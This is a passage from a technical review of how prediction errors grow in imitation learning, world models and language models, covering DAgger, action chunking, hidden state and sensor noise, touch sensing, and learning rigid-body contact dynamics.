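Diffusion policies, whose randomness depends on the state, did better than ordinary behavior cloning in the simulations. So did policies that output chunks of actions, which don't react to every state. The expert in the simulations had only one way of doing the task, so engineers' usual justification for diffusion policies, that experts have several, doesn't apply. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that averaging over different actions explains less of the advantage than many researchers had assumed.

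More informative data can also limit how errors grow. If the expert's recorded states are spread smoothly over a region, and the expert can steer back from disturbances, the error of plain behavior cloning in use grows at most in proportion to the horizon. In principle, a learner that knew the dynamics could also limit this growth by rejecting every policy that makes the system unstable. Its error in use would then stay within a constant multiple of its training error.

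### What carries over to world models

The theorem is about policies and doesn't prove that rollouts of world models diverge exponentially. In the theorem, half of the loop is the real world, which the learner doesn't know. But when a world model runs on a fixed list of actions, the whole loop is inside the computer, so engineers can measure whether the model amplifies errors and change it if it does.

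Some of the reasoning carries over. A continuous prediction is almost never exactly right, so every step contributes some error. A low loss on recorded states is weak evidence that the model will be accurate in states it reaches through its own errors. Recordings of careful experts may not be enough to determine the response to a disturbance, much as the videos in which people always handled soft peaches gently were consistent with two theories of bruising.

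The bound also applies directly to planning with a world model in one case, when the model is learned only from expert recordings. The bound holds for every way of learning from those recordings, and planning can't supply information they don't contain. If the resulting planner acts as a simple policy, its errors are subject to the same exponential growth. In the unstable case, this is true of any planner.

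### Gathering corrections

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner trains on the expert's recordings. It then runs its own policy and records the situations it gets into, and the expert marks the right action for each one. The learner adds these examples to the data, trains again and repeats the process. The error rate ε is now measured over the situations the policy gets into, including those its own mistakes lead to.

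If the policy achieves an error rate ε in those situations, the extra cost is at most uHε, where u is the largest extra cost of one mistake if the expert takes over right after it. When an expert could recover within a few steps, as after drifting a few centimeters to one side of a peach, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the horizon H. When a mistake is permanent, such as bruising the peach, u can be as large as H, and the guarantee is no better than before.

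Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Adding more of the expert's laps didn't help ordinary behavior cloning, because the laps were nearly all alike and never included a return to the middle of the track. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the recordings never included a player right up against one, and the cloned player often got stuck there.

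DAgger needs an expert between rounds to label the correct action in the situations the learner reached, including those it reached by mistake. Letting the learner make mistakes is easy in a game, but a real car can't be allowed to drift into a wall to collect those labels.

### Wide coverage in the data

Recordings of an expert can also show how to recover from errors. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a method that adds noise to the expert's movements during some of the recordings, so that the expert has to correct the resulting errors.

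In systems A and B, the noise would move p away from zero. The expert would respond with −1.2p in one system and 0.95p in the other, and the learner could copy the right response. Zhang and colleagues prove that noise of a fixed strength, equal in all directions, keeps errors from growing exponentially when the expert can recover from disturbances. The learner doesn't need a second round with the expert. On a simulated running robot, strong enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that go back to the expert repeatedly.

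Their result indicates that, contrary to the common view, a learner can be taught to correct mistakes without first making them itself. The method still requires disturbances large enough to be informative but small enough to be safe.

### Action chunking

Carrying out actions in chunks can reduce errors even though the robot gets no feedback during a chunk, because feedback only helps if the policy responds correctly to errors. Behavior cloning never trained the policy's response to situations off the expert's path. In the example with p and q, the learner's own response makes the error grow.

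A policy that outputs chunks of actions reacts less often. Between reactions, errors shrink by the factor ρ at each step if the system is stable. Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently long chunks then prevent exponential error growth. They argue that many robots meet this stability condition because the policy sends target positions to a fast low-level controller, which pulls the arm toward them and damps small deviations.

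The same method does harm if the world is not stable on its own. A robot balancing on two legs, for example, needs constant correction. At L = 1.1, an existing error grows to almost 7 times its size over a chunk of 20 steps without feedback.

### Short rollouts from real states

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists short rollouts as a common response to growing error in world models. The program starts many short rollouts from states the robot recorded, instead of predicting 50 steps in a row, so each rollout begins with zero error. With ε = 1 mm and L = 1.1, ten rollouts of five steps have an error of at most 6.1 mm each, compared with 1.16 m for a single rollout of 50. Replanning after every new camera image has a similar effect on a working robot.

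But a five-step rollout may end before anything important happens. Many methods therefore add a value function, a learned estimate of the total reward that will follow the last imagined step. This replaces the error of a long rollout with the error of the estimate, so it helps only if the estimate is accurate.

Another option is to predict many steps without feeding predictions back into the model. In *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, Song, Wang and Li (2026) train a world model that takes the present state and a chunk of actions and outputs all the resulting states in one pass. Ordinary methods train the policy by sending gradients, the signals that adjust it, back through every step of a rollout. These gradients can explode or vanish because each step multiplies them again. Predicting the chunk in one pass helps with training by avoiding this long chain. Song and colleagues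 report better average results than several established methods on simulated humanoid tasks, and they also used the method to get a real four-legged robot to walk on two legs. In operation, the robot carries out only the first action of each chunk before observing again.

### Training a model on its own outputs

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes Data as Demonstrator, a counterpart to DAgger for prediction. The model makes a rollout from a recorded starting point, then trains to predict the next recorded state from each state in the rollout. No expert has to label anything, because the recording already contains the correct next states. The model learns to move back toward the real path, which has much the same effect as lowering L.

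Training a model on its own rollouts can go wrong when several futures are possible. If a car swerves left in the rollout but swerved right in the recording, pairing the rollout state with the recorded next state teaches the model that cars jump across the road.

A simpler variant trains a model directly on its accuracy several steps ahead. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when this is worthwhile for stable linear systems. If the observations show the full state, a one-step model has the lowest error in the long run, even when it is rolled out. Predicting each future step separately means learning many more parameters from the same data.

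The result changes when part of the state is hidden or the sensors are noisy. Suppose an offset shrinks to 0.9 times its size at each step, and half of the variance in each reading is noise. The best one-step prediction is then 0.45 times the reading. Applying it five times gives 0.02 times the reading, whereas the best direct prediction for five steps ahead is 0.30 times the reading. The one-step model discounts for noise at every step, although the noise entered only once. Somalwar and colleagues prove that direct multi-step prediction can greatly reduce this kind of error. Since robots rarely observe the full state, this result favors multi-step training in practice, to the extent that results for linear systems carry over to robots.

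### Does a long text have to go wrong?

LeCun has argued in talks since 2023 that language models have an error problem that no amount of training will fix. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

At e = 1% and n = 500, this is 0.66%. On this view, long answers are almost certain to be wrong.

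The chance of making no mistake is the product of the chances of avoiding one at each step, so the multiplication is sound if e can differ from token to token. Treating e as a constant is the problem, because most tokens in a text are nearly certain given the ones before, such as the second half of a familiar name. If only 10 of the 500 tokens carry a real risk, at 1% each, the whole answer has no mistakes about 90% of the time. Under the conditions of Foster, Block and Misra, the average risk per token also falls as texts get longer, so the product doesn't have to shrink.

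LeCun's formula also assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. Suppose instead that a model goes wrong with probability 1% per token but, once wrong, corrects itself with probability 10% per token. The probability that it is on track then levels off at about 91%, however long the text gets. A model does this when it writes out a calculation, reaches a contradiction and starts again. Reinforcement learning encourages such corrections because it trains a language model on text that the model itself wrote, including its mistakes, much as DAgger trains a policy on situations that the policy itself reached.

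Whether something counts as a mistake also depends on what it is compared with. In the alternating-digits example, 225 of 500 digits differed from the original, but a reader who saw only the output would notice about five places where a digit repeats. In most texts, a word that differs from the original is another acceptable word.

In an early experiment, Ross and colleagues trained a program to read handwritten words letter by letter, using its own guess at the previous letter as a clue. Without the clue, it got 82% of the letters right. With the clue, it got 83.6% right when trained only on correct previous letters, and 85.5% when trained with DAgger. Feeding back its own guesses did some harm, but the clue still improved accuracy. The researchers point out that the previous guess was only a small part of the input. The image of each new letter was fresh evidence that earlier mistakes could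 not alter.

Language agents now get fresh evidence too, when they run a program and read the error message. Suppose an agent uses 100,000 tokens per task and completes half of its tasks. If e were 1%, its chance of completing a task would be about one in 10^436. To complete half, it would need an e below one in 100,000.

Such an agent would still fail at half its tasks, and with the same risk per token it would fail at three quarters of tasks twice as long. So LeCun is right that errors can accumulate over long tasks, but the formula doesn't show that nothing can be done about it.

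His formula fits some physical tasks better, because a robot can't undo some mistakes, such as bruising a peach. A robot does at least get a new camera image after each movement, but a world model gets no new observations during a rollout. If its predicted peach is 10 centimeters from where the real one would be, it has no observation to correct the error.

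## Theory and measurement: hidden state and sensor noise

The error bounds so far assumed that a rollout starts from the true state. A robot or a car has to start from its sensor readings, which leave out part of the state and distort the rest, so the world model's estimate of the state can be wrong before the rollout begins.

### A probability for every possible state

The standard description of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought into AI from operations research. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a reward for taking each action in each state. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′. O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observation o after action a has led to s′. The machine never receives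 s itself. It keeps a belief state b, which gives every state s a probability b(s), and updates it after each action and observation:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

Summing over all the states the machine may have been in predicts where the action has taken it. Multiplying by O gives more weight to the states that fit the new observation, and dividing by the overall probability of that observation makes the probabilities add up to one.

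In an example by Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot stands in a row of four squares and can recognize only the third. It is equally likely to start in any of the other three. When it tries to move east, it succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes west, and it stays put if a wall is in the way. If it tries to move east once and doesn't see the third square, the probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares are 10%, 45% and 45%. If it tries again and still doesn't see the third square, they are 10%, 16% and 74%. Although the three squares look identical, the robot can estimate its position from its history of moves.

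Now take a car approaching a parked van. Suppose that a pedestrian is near the van 5% of the time, and that the van would hide that pedestrian from the car's camera 80% of the time. The camera shows nobody. A hidden pedestrian accounts for 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 of all cases, and an empty street for 0.95, so the probability that someone is there is

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.95) = 4.0%

Seeing nobody has barely lowered the risk. If the van would hide a pedestrian only 10% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.005 / 0.955, or about 0.5%. Both figures assume that the camera detects everyone in view. The most likely state is an empty street in both cases, so a program that kept only the most likely state would pass both vans at the same speed. Kaelbling and colleagues reject that shortcut because a machine has to take its own uncertainty into account.

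Recording more frames from the same spot doesn't help, because the van blocks the same line of sight in all of them. After ten empty frames, the risk is still 4%. A program that treated the frames as independent, each with an 80% chance of missing the pedestrian, would calculate a risk of 0.6%, about seven times too low.

A correctly computed belief contains all the useful information from the machine's past, so the machine needs no other record, but computing it exactly is rarely possible. For example, twenty objects that could each be in any of 100 places have 10^40 possible joint arrangements. Engineers often use a Kalman filter, which reduces the belief to a single bell curve, but one bell curve can't represent a belief split almost entirely between two places, such as the same corner on the fourth and seventh floors. Most learned world models compress the history into a vector or keep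 some past frames, with no guarantee that the result implies the right probabilities.

### Objects, properties and intentions

An object hidden behind a van can at least be seen from somewhere else. If the car moves toward the middle of the road, its camera can see further around the van, and the chance that a pedestrian stays hidden might fall from 80% to 10%. A POMDP doesn't need a special category for such a move, because every action both changes the world and yields information. Driving on would also reveal whether anyone was there, but with a much higher risk of hitting them.

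No viewpoint reveals an object's mass or friction. A robot has to find these out by acting, and one action may not be enough. Suppose it pushes a tray of peaches across a table with a force of 2 newtons and the tray accelerates at 1 m/s². The acceleration is F/m − μg, where F is the force, m the mass, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration of gravity. A tray of 1 kg with μ of about 0.1 fits the result, and so does a tray of 0.5 kg with μ of about 0.3. A second push of 3 newtons tells them apart, since the first tray would accelerate at 2 m/s² and the second at 3 m/s². (In practice friction also varies from one push to the next.)

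A world model can't account for a physical property if its inputs contain no evidence of it. In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) varied the floor's friction under a simulated two-legged walker. On the most slippery floors the walker's reward fell from about 650 to about 200, yet the world model's imagined rollouts departed from constant-velocity motion by about the same amount on every floor. However, each rollout began from only five observations, covering about an eighth of a second, which is less than one cycle of the walker's gait. Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too little evidence to infer the friction. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that fails to use evidence of friction from one that didn't receive enough of it.

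Other people's intentions are hidden even from good sensors. Suppose that 20% of drivers waiting in a side road are about to pull out, and that 60% of those creep forward first, compared with 10% of the others. If a car creeps forward, the probability that it will pull out is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08), or 60%. A sharper camera would hardly improve this estimate, because the remaining uncertainty is about what the driver intends, and the driver may not have decided yet.

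### Choosing which frames to keep

The simplest remedy for hidden state is to remember what the cameras have already shown, but video takes up a lot of memory. *DreamFAR* (2026), a world model from Amazon FAR and three universities, predicts what three cameras will show as a pair of robot arms makes a given series of movements. It uses 193 tokens per time step and ten time steps per second, so one minute takes 115,800 tokens, about as many as a novel. The model receives the last five seconds in full and at most eight older frames.

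Its designers chose to keep frames from when a gripper makes or breaks contact with an object, because that is when the robot changes the scene. The network predicts whether each arm is touching something, and the program stores a frame whenever either prediction changes. Later, the program retrieves stored frames in which the grippers were in positions similar to their current ones, with a preference for recent frames, and adds the first frame of the episode. When a wrist camera returns to a bin, the program therefore retrieves the frame from the last time the robot let go of something there. A separate vision-language model supplied the contact labels during training, but in a rollout the program uses the network's own predictions.

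To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers trained three small-memory versions on 4,600 episodes of a robot organizing condiment bottles. In one rollout, the wrist camera turns away from a bin of bottles and then back. The version without memory showed an empty bin. The version that stored a frame every second showed the wrong bottles, and the version that stored contact frames showed the right ones. The average gain over rollouts of up to 60 seconds was modest. On PSNR, a logarithmic measure of how closely pixels match, the versions scored 18.7, 19.0 and 19.3 decibels, in that order, so contact memory lowered the squared error by roughly 13% compared with no memory. An average over all pixels probably understates the benefit, since the contents of the bin fill a small part of the picture.

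*DreamFAR* also outperformed three other world models when all four were trained on the same 3,500 hours of public robot data. In one-minute rollouts on 1,000 new episodes, it averaged 16.4 decibels, against 15.8 for the next best, Cosmos-Predict 2.5. The models differ in much more than memory, so this comparison is weaker evidence about memory than the bottle test.

This kind of memory can return only what a camera recorded, and it stores frames only when the robot's grippers touch or release something. If a person moved a bottle while the cameras pointed elsewhere, the program would retrieve an outdated frame.

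### What noise does to velocity

Sensors also misreport things in plain view. Suppose that position readings have independent random errors with standard deviation σ, and that a program estimates velocity from two readings, z(1) and z(2), taken a time Δt apart:

v̂ = (z(2) − z(1)) / Δt

The variances of the two errors add up to 2σ², so the standard deviation of the velocity error is

√2 · σ / Δt

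With 2 cm of noise and ten readings a second, the velocity error is 1.41 × 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.28 m/s, a fifth of walking speed. Over three seconds, this error shifts a pedestrian's predicted position by 85 cm, even if the model of walking is perfect. Estimating acceleration takes three readings, and the error is √6 · σ / Δt², or 4.9 m/s², half the acceleration of a falling object.

A faster sensor makes the two-reading estimate worse. At 100 readings a second, the velocity error is 2.8 m/s, because the same noise is divided by a shorter time. Fitting a straight line through 11 readings spread over one second reduces the error to 0.02 m/s. But the line reflects the whole second, so if a pedestrian was walking at 1.4 m/s and stopped half a second ago, the estimated speed is still 0.7 m/s.

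Noise also biases what a model learns. Suppose a world model learns how far objects travel in one second from their measured velocity. If the true velocities vary around zero with variance V and the measurement noise has variance N, the fitted slope is too small by the factor

V / (V + N)

With true velocities that typically vary by 0.5 m/s and the noise of 0.28 m/s from above, the factor is 0.25 / 0.33, or 0.76. The model learns that an object measured at 1 m/s travels 76 cm in a second. This is the best guess for that sensor, since a high reading is partly noise, and more data from it won't change the result. But the model has not learned the physical relation between velocity and distance. If engineers install a better sensor, or the robot itself sets the object moving at exactly 1 m/s, the object travels the full meter and the prediction is 24 cm short. Estimating velocity from many readings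 reduces the bias because it reduces N.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that are the same every time. If images reach the planner 0.1 seconds late, a car at 50 km/h has moved 1.4 m since they were taken. A camera that has turned half a degree in its mount misplaces a pedestrian 50 m away by 44 cm in every frame. A program can correct for a known delay or rotation, but a knock to the camera changes the rotation without warning. Weather is harder to correct for, because fog reduces contrast across the whole image, most of all for distant objects, and lasts for thousands of frames.

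### A driving model with degraded cameras

*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) measured how such conditions affect Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters. The model is a policy, not a world model, but it must infer the state of the road from the same kind of images. From several camera views and the car's recent motion, it outputs a short written explanation and a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. The researchers ran it on 1,996 recorded scenes, first with clean images and then with eight kinds of artificial degradation. They compared each path with the one the car had taken in the recording.

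| Images | Average error | Explanation changed | Path shift above 5 m, summed over 64 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.00 m | – | – |
| Noise, level 10 | 2.01 m | 18% | 19% |
| Noise, level 30 | 2.07 m | 35% | 49% |
| Noise, level 50 | 2.16 m | 45% | 61% |
| Noise, level 70 | 2.30 m | 53% | 71% |
| Darkened | 2.06 m | 39% | 52% |
| Brightened | 2.06 m | 32% | 35% |
| Light fog (500 m visibility) | 2.06 m | 17% | 18% |
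| Dense fog (100 m visibility) | 2.09 m | 34% | 47% |

The average error rose by at most 15% and stayed far below the 6.32 m of a simple forecast in which the car keeps its speed and direction. Individual paths changed more than the average error did, because some moved closer to the recorded path while others moved away.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj measure the total shift across 64 points as the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. A total of 5 m therefore corresponds to a typical shift of about 0.6 m per point. That could matter beside a parked car, but it doesn't support their description of a 5 m shift as enough to carry a car across several lanes at highway speed.

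The model's written explanations are more worrying. In one case, the explanation changed from keeping a distance from the car ahead to keeping the lane on the grounds that nothing needed attention. On average, the path shifted 5.3 times as much when the explanation changed as when the explanation stayed the same. The wording was just as confident with noisy images as with clean ones, whereas a correct belief state would have become less certain.

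Smoothing or compressing the images before the model received them gave no significant improvement. The filters reduced the largest path shifts but increased the smallest. The researchers suggest that smoothing itself disturbs images the model would have handled well. Part of this pattern would arise by chance, because cases chosen for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one when rerun.

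Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, used the same runs to estimate how much noise each driving task tolerates before the average error rises by 15%. The limit was about level 50 for keeping a lane or following another car, and at least 70, the highest level tested, for stop signals and intersections. Their explanation is that traffic lights stand out even in a noisy image, while holding a position in a lane takes precise measurement. The ranking is tentative because the uncertainty is large, with a plausible range of 10 to 70 for lane keeping.

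Both papers probably understate the problem. The tests were open loop, so a bad path never led the car into a worse situation. The artificial noise was also independent from frame to frame, which makes it easier to average out than errors from a dirty lens, which persist across frames.

### What touch adds

A camera often can't show whether a hand is touching an object or hovering a few millimeters above it. *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (Higuera, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) compares a world model trained on video alone with one trained on video plus touch. Cameras inside the robot's soft fingertips recorded touch by filming how the fingertip surface deformed. When the robot swept its hand just above a cloth, the video-only model predicted that the cloth would move, while the model with touch mostly left it in place. Over five tasks, touch lowered the error in the predicted paths of moving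 objects by about 33% and the false movement of stationary ones by about 29%, although false movement increased somewhat in a task with a marker pen. The paper also reports up to 35% higher success when a real robot planned with the touch model, but with only five trials per task.

In *ContactWorld*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test that varied only the sensors and kept the world model and planner the same. Across 12 simulated tasks, the squared error of a rollout grew about 13-fold between the first and sixth step with a wrist camera alone, and about 10-fold with touch images added. Replacing the camera image with a cloud of 3D points from a depth camera cut the growth to 4.6-fold, and adding touch images to the point cloud lowered it to 3.9-fold.

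Slower error growth didn't reliably bring more success. With 3D points alone, the simulated robot completed 32.1% of its tasks. Adding touch images made its predictions steadier but lowered this to 30.7%, while adding touch data as a map of forces raised it to 36.1%. The gain was larger on a real arm, where force maps raised success from 31.7% to 55.8% over four tasks, with 120 trials for each setup. On one task, plugging in a USB connector, successes rose from 2 in 30 trials to 9 in 30. The force map shows which side of the plug is pressing on the socket, which a camera can't see.

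Zhang and colleagues also had a robot find and grasp an eraser inside a box that blocked the view from the front. With a front camera, the robot succeeded once in 30 trials, and 5 times when they added force maps. With a wrist camera that could see into the box, it succeeded 9 times without force maps and 15 times with them. The better viewpoint helped more than touch, and the two together worked best.

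Touch doesn't solve every contact task. In *WorldArena 2.0*, Shang, Tang and colleagues added touch to several video world models in a simulator. The best of them, Wan2.2, plugged in an HDMI connector in every trial but never lifted a bottle. A policy without a world model lifted the bottle 80% of the time. The researchers attribute Wan2.2's failure to weak planning over long horizons. They didn't test the same models without touch, so the results don't show how much touch contributed.

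Touch readings are also sparse. *VT-WAM* (2026) reports that in six real tasks the touch signal appeared mainly around short moments of contact, so most of a recording contains almost no touch information. The soft fingertips wear out and vary from one to the next, so Higuera and colleagues retrained part of their touch network on their own sensors.

### Hidden state in text

A language model has no sensor noise because it receives the exact tokens in the text. A misspelling is part of that text, not an error in reading it. An earlier sentence also remains available word for word as long as it fits in the model's input, whereas a robot cannot observe the contents of a bin once its camera turns away.

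The writer's knowledge and intentions, however, are as hidden as a driver's. If w stands for everything relevant about the writer that isn't on the page, the best prediction of the next token is

p(next | text) = Σ p(next | text, w) p(w | text)

Hidden state alone can't explain why text has been easier to model, because text has hidden state too. Halfway through a detective story, the author knows who the murderer is, but a good language model has to spread its probability over the suspects. Each new token also changes how probable each possible writer is, just as each observation changes a belief state.

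Hidden state is less damaging in text for two reasons. Writers know that readers can't see into their heads, so they usually include what a reader needs, while nobody arranges a street so that a camera can see what matters. A language model writing a story can also choose the hidden facts itself, such as who the murderer is, and the rest of the story only has to be consistent with them. A robot can't choose the weight of a tray, because the tray already has one.

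The second advantage disappears when the response has to get a fact right. If a user asks a chatbot to correct the date in a report that contains two dates, only the user knows which one is wrong. The chatbot can ask, which gathers information as the robot's second push on the tray did. Answering takes the user a few seconds, but a robot that squeezes a peach to check how soft it is may bruise it.

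## Laboratory experiments on contact and friction

A robot that squeezes a peach needs to predict how the contact will change the peach's motion. Researchers have studied this kind of prediction mostly with simple rigid objects, such as a plastic cube tossed onto a table or a steel block pushed across one. These experiments can separate difficulties that occur together in a working robot.

### Impact, sticking and slipping

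Most robotics simulators calculate contact between rigid objects from a few rules, which Pfrommer, Halm and Posa (2020) set out in *ContactNets*. Let φ be the gap between two surfaces and N the force with which they press on each other. Then

φ ≥ 0, N ≥ 0, φN = 0

The surfaces can't overlap, they can push but not pull, and they push only while the gap is zero. Friction F acts along the surface, and Coulomb's law limits it to

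F ≤ μN

where μ is the friction coefficient. The surfaces stick as long as a force within this limit is enough to hold them. Beyond the limit they slip, and friction then stays at μN and points against the motion. For example, a cube of 0.37 kg on a table with μ = 0.5 stays where it is under a sideways push of 1.7 newtons but slides under a push of 1.9.

Impact is more abrupt. A cube that falls 12 cm lands at 1.5 m/s and can lose that speed in less than the 7 milliseconds between two frames of a fast camera. A timing error of one millisecond changes the measured speed by 1 cm/s during free fall, but by as much as 1.5 m/s at landing.

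A tiny difference in tilt can also determine which way a cube tumbles. Suppose a 10 cm cube is momentarily at rest on one edge, with its center of mass almost exactly above that edge. If the edge doesn't slip, a cube tilted 0.1 degrees to either side lies flat on that side about 0.7 seconds later. Because the tilt grows exponentially, measuring the starting tilt ten times as precisely would extend the prediction by only 0.23 seconds.

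### A simulated die at three stiffnesses

Contact of this kind is hard for any method to predict. Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, tested whether it is also hard to learn. They simulated a 10 cm die tumbling onto a floor in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. MuJoCo lets objects sink slightly into each other and pushes them apart like a damped spring:

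r̈ ≈ −kr − bṙ

Here r is the depth of the overlap, the dots mark its speed and acceleration, b is the damping and k is the stiffness. A higher k makes the die stop more suddenly.

For each of three stiffnesses, the researchers generated 10,000 training trajectories and 1,000 more for evaluation, with measurement noise of about 1 mm and 1 degree. They tuned a separate neural network for each stiffness to predict the die's next velocity from its last 16 states. They also ran MuJoCo from the same noisy measurements. Its equations are exactly right, so any errors it made came only from the noise.

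| | Soft | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiffness k | 100 | 300 | 2,500 |
| Deepest sinking into the floor | 40 mm | 26 mm | 12 mm |
| True simulator, one-step squared error | 0.0032 | 0.011 | 0.084 |
| True simulator, position error over 50 steps | 2.9% of width | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| True simulator, rotation error over 50 steps | 2.8° | 3.3° | 4.0° |

Noise alone does not explain the networks' errors. With plenty of data, their excess training error (the amount above the true simulator's error) was nearly ten times as high for the hard die as for the soft one. Their generalization error (the further rise in error on new data) was also about ten times as high. Increasing the training set from 50 to 5,000 trajectories cut generalization error more than 100-fold for the soft and medium dies but less than 10-fold for the hard one.

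The gap was largest in rollouts of 50 steps, about a third of a second. A network trained on 5,000 trajectories of the hard die did worse than one trained on 50 trajectories of the soft die, so stiffness reduced data efficiency at least 100-fold. Over the same 50 steps, the true simulator's errors were only about one and a half times as large for the hard die as for the soft one, while the networks' errors were at least ten times the simulator's.

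The experiment may understate the problem for real objects, because even the hard die sinks into the floor by more than a tenth of its width, while a real plastic cube hardly deforms.

### Smooth fits and sudden stops

Parmar and colleagues attribute the result to a conflict between contact and the way networks fit data. Many different functions can fit the same training examples, and ordinary training tends to find a smooth one. Engineers often encourage this with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Smoothness usually helps keep a network from fitting noise, but an object's velocity is almost a step function near impact.

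A mass launched upward from a height of 1 m illustrates the conflict. The network has to predict the mass's velocity one second later. If the launch speed is 4 m/s, the mass is still in the air and falling at 5.8 m/s. At 3.8 m/s, it has already hit the floor and stopped. Near the threshold between these outcomes, a smooth curve through noisy examples gives intermediate speeds that the mass never has. Pfrommer and colleagues found that a network trained on this problem predicted that the mass would sink well below the floor. Parmar and colleagues studied a version with a springy floor and found that the error was about five times as large for a stiff floor as for a soft one.

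Parmar and colleagues got their best results on the hard die with no weight decay, which allows steeper functions, whereas a little weight decay helped on the softer dies. But according to *Simultaneous Learning of Contact and Continuous Dynamics* (Bianchini, Halm and Posa, 2023), a single network that captures stiff contact becomes extremely sensitive to its inputs, so small measurement errors can cause large prediction errors.

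Small changes in text can also have abrupt effects, such as adding "not" to an instruction. But "not" is a separate token, and training can give it an internal representation far from those of other words, so the network doesn't have to produce opposite outputs for inputs that differ by a tenth of a degree.

### Building the rules of contact into the model

Pfrommer and colleagues had already proposed solving this by having the model learn only quantities that vary smoothly. In the falling-mass example, the unknown is the height of the floor. The gap between mass and floor varies smoothly with the mass's position, and the rule that the gap can't become negative produces the sudden stop. For a cube, ContactNets learns the positions of the corners, the orientation of the floor and the friction. A conventional solver then calculates the contact forces.

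Training such a model on its prediction errors would reintroduce the jump, because a slight change in the estimated floor height can turn a predicted landing into a miss. ContactNets avoids this by working backward from the recording. For each pair of successive states, the program searches for contact forces that would produce the observed change in velocity. The loss measures how much of the change remains unexplained and how far the forces violate the rules of contact, for example by pushing across a gap or failing to oppose sliding. Because the outcome is known from the recording and only the forces are unknown, the search is a convex problem, which means it has no false minima.

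The researchers tossed a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden surface, tracked it with three cameras at 148 frames per second and kept 570 good tosses. After training on 32 tosses, ContactNets predicted the cube's position about as well as an ordinary network trained on 256, and its rotation better. The ordinary network also received the exact equations of free flight, which made its task easier because it had to learn only the contact forces. It still predicted that the cube would sink into the surface by more than 20% of the cube's width on average, and more training data hardly reduced this error. The simpler of two ContactNets versions, which describes the cube by its corners, averaged just under 2%.

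ContactNets assumes that objects are rigid, that they don't bounce and that their motion between contacts is already known. Bianchini and colleagues dropped the last assumption and had a robot arm toss a pair of jointed blocks more than 500 times. Their method predicted the blocks' positions better than the alternatives, but its predictions still differed significantly from the real motion, and no method predicted the rotation well. They had not yet tested their method on a robot arm's own dynamics or on several objects at once.

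### Learning contact without the rules

In *Graph network simulators can learn discontinuous, rigid contact dynamics* (2023), Allen, Guevara and colleagues disputed the need for built-in contact rules. A graph network is a general-purpose neural network that represents an object as points connected by links. After training on only 8 to 16 trajectories, their network predicted real cube tosses more accurately than highly engineered robotics simulators. They concluded that rigid contact is not a fundamental problem for deep networks with a suitable architecture.

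In *Benchmarking Rigid Body Contact Models*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built a network of this type. Each corner of the object is a point in the graph, and the links between points hold the corners' relative positions. The network also receives each corner's five most recent velocities and its distance from the floor. It then predicts each corner's acceleration. Nothing forces the corners to keep their distances from one another, so after the rollout a program fits the object's true shape to the predicted positions.

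This design may explain why graph networks do better than the networks in the die experiment. A network that receives only the die's position and orientation must compute the locations of its eight corners to predict an impact. A graph network can apply the same rule to every corner, that it stops when its distance to the floor reaches zero, and each toss provides several examples of that rule. The network contains no law of contact, but in Guo and colleagues' version its inputs include the gap φ on which the law depends.

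Guo and colleagues compared their graph network with a tuned physics simulator and a hybrid of the two on 12,000 simulated tosses of 17 objects. No method was best in every situation, and accuracy generally fell with bouncier materials, more complex shapes and more objects. The graph network also let cubes sink into each other much further than into the floor. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contain few examples of any particular collision between cubes because two cubes can collide anywhere and from any direction, while a cube always hits the floor at the same height.

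### What later comparisons added

In *Neural Robot Dynamics*, Xu, Heiden and colleagues (2025) used the real cube tosses again to test a method they call NeRD. Conventional software detects where surfaces are close or touching. A network then predicts the motion from the contact points, the direction each surface faces and the distances between surfaces. They trained one version only on real tosses and another on simulated tosses first and then real ones. They tested both on 85 real tosses held out from training.

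| Model | Position error | Rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Warp, a conventional simulator | 3.6 cm | 22° |
| Graph network (Allen and colleagues) | 3.2 cm | Not measured |
| NeRD, real tosses only | 2.3 cm | 16° |
| NeRD, simulated then real tosses | 1.8 cm | 15° |
| ContactNets | 1.7 cm | 14° |

The graph network was only slightly more accurate than the simulator here, and its position error was almost twice that of ContactNets. Its training code was unavailable, so Xu and colleagues used the model Allen and colleagues had released and couldn't retrain it under the same conditions as the others. Conventional simulators also improve with tuning. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) fitted the settings of three simulators to tosses of the same cube, and Bianchini and colleagues cite its results as evidence that rigid-body rules already work reasonably well for simple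 objects.

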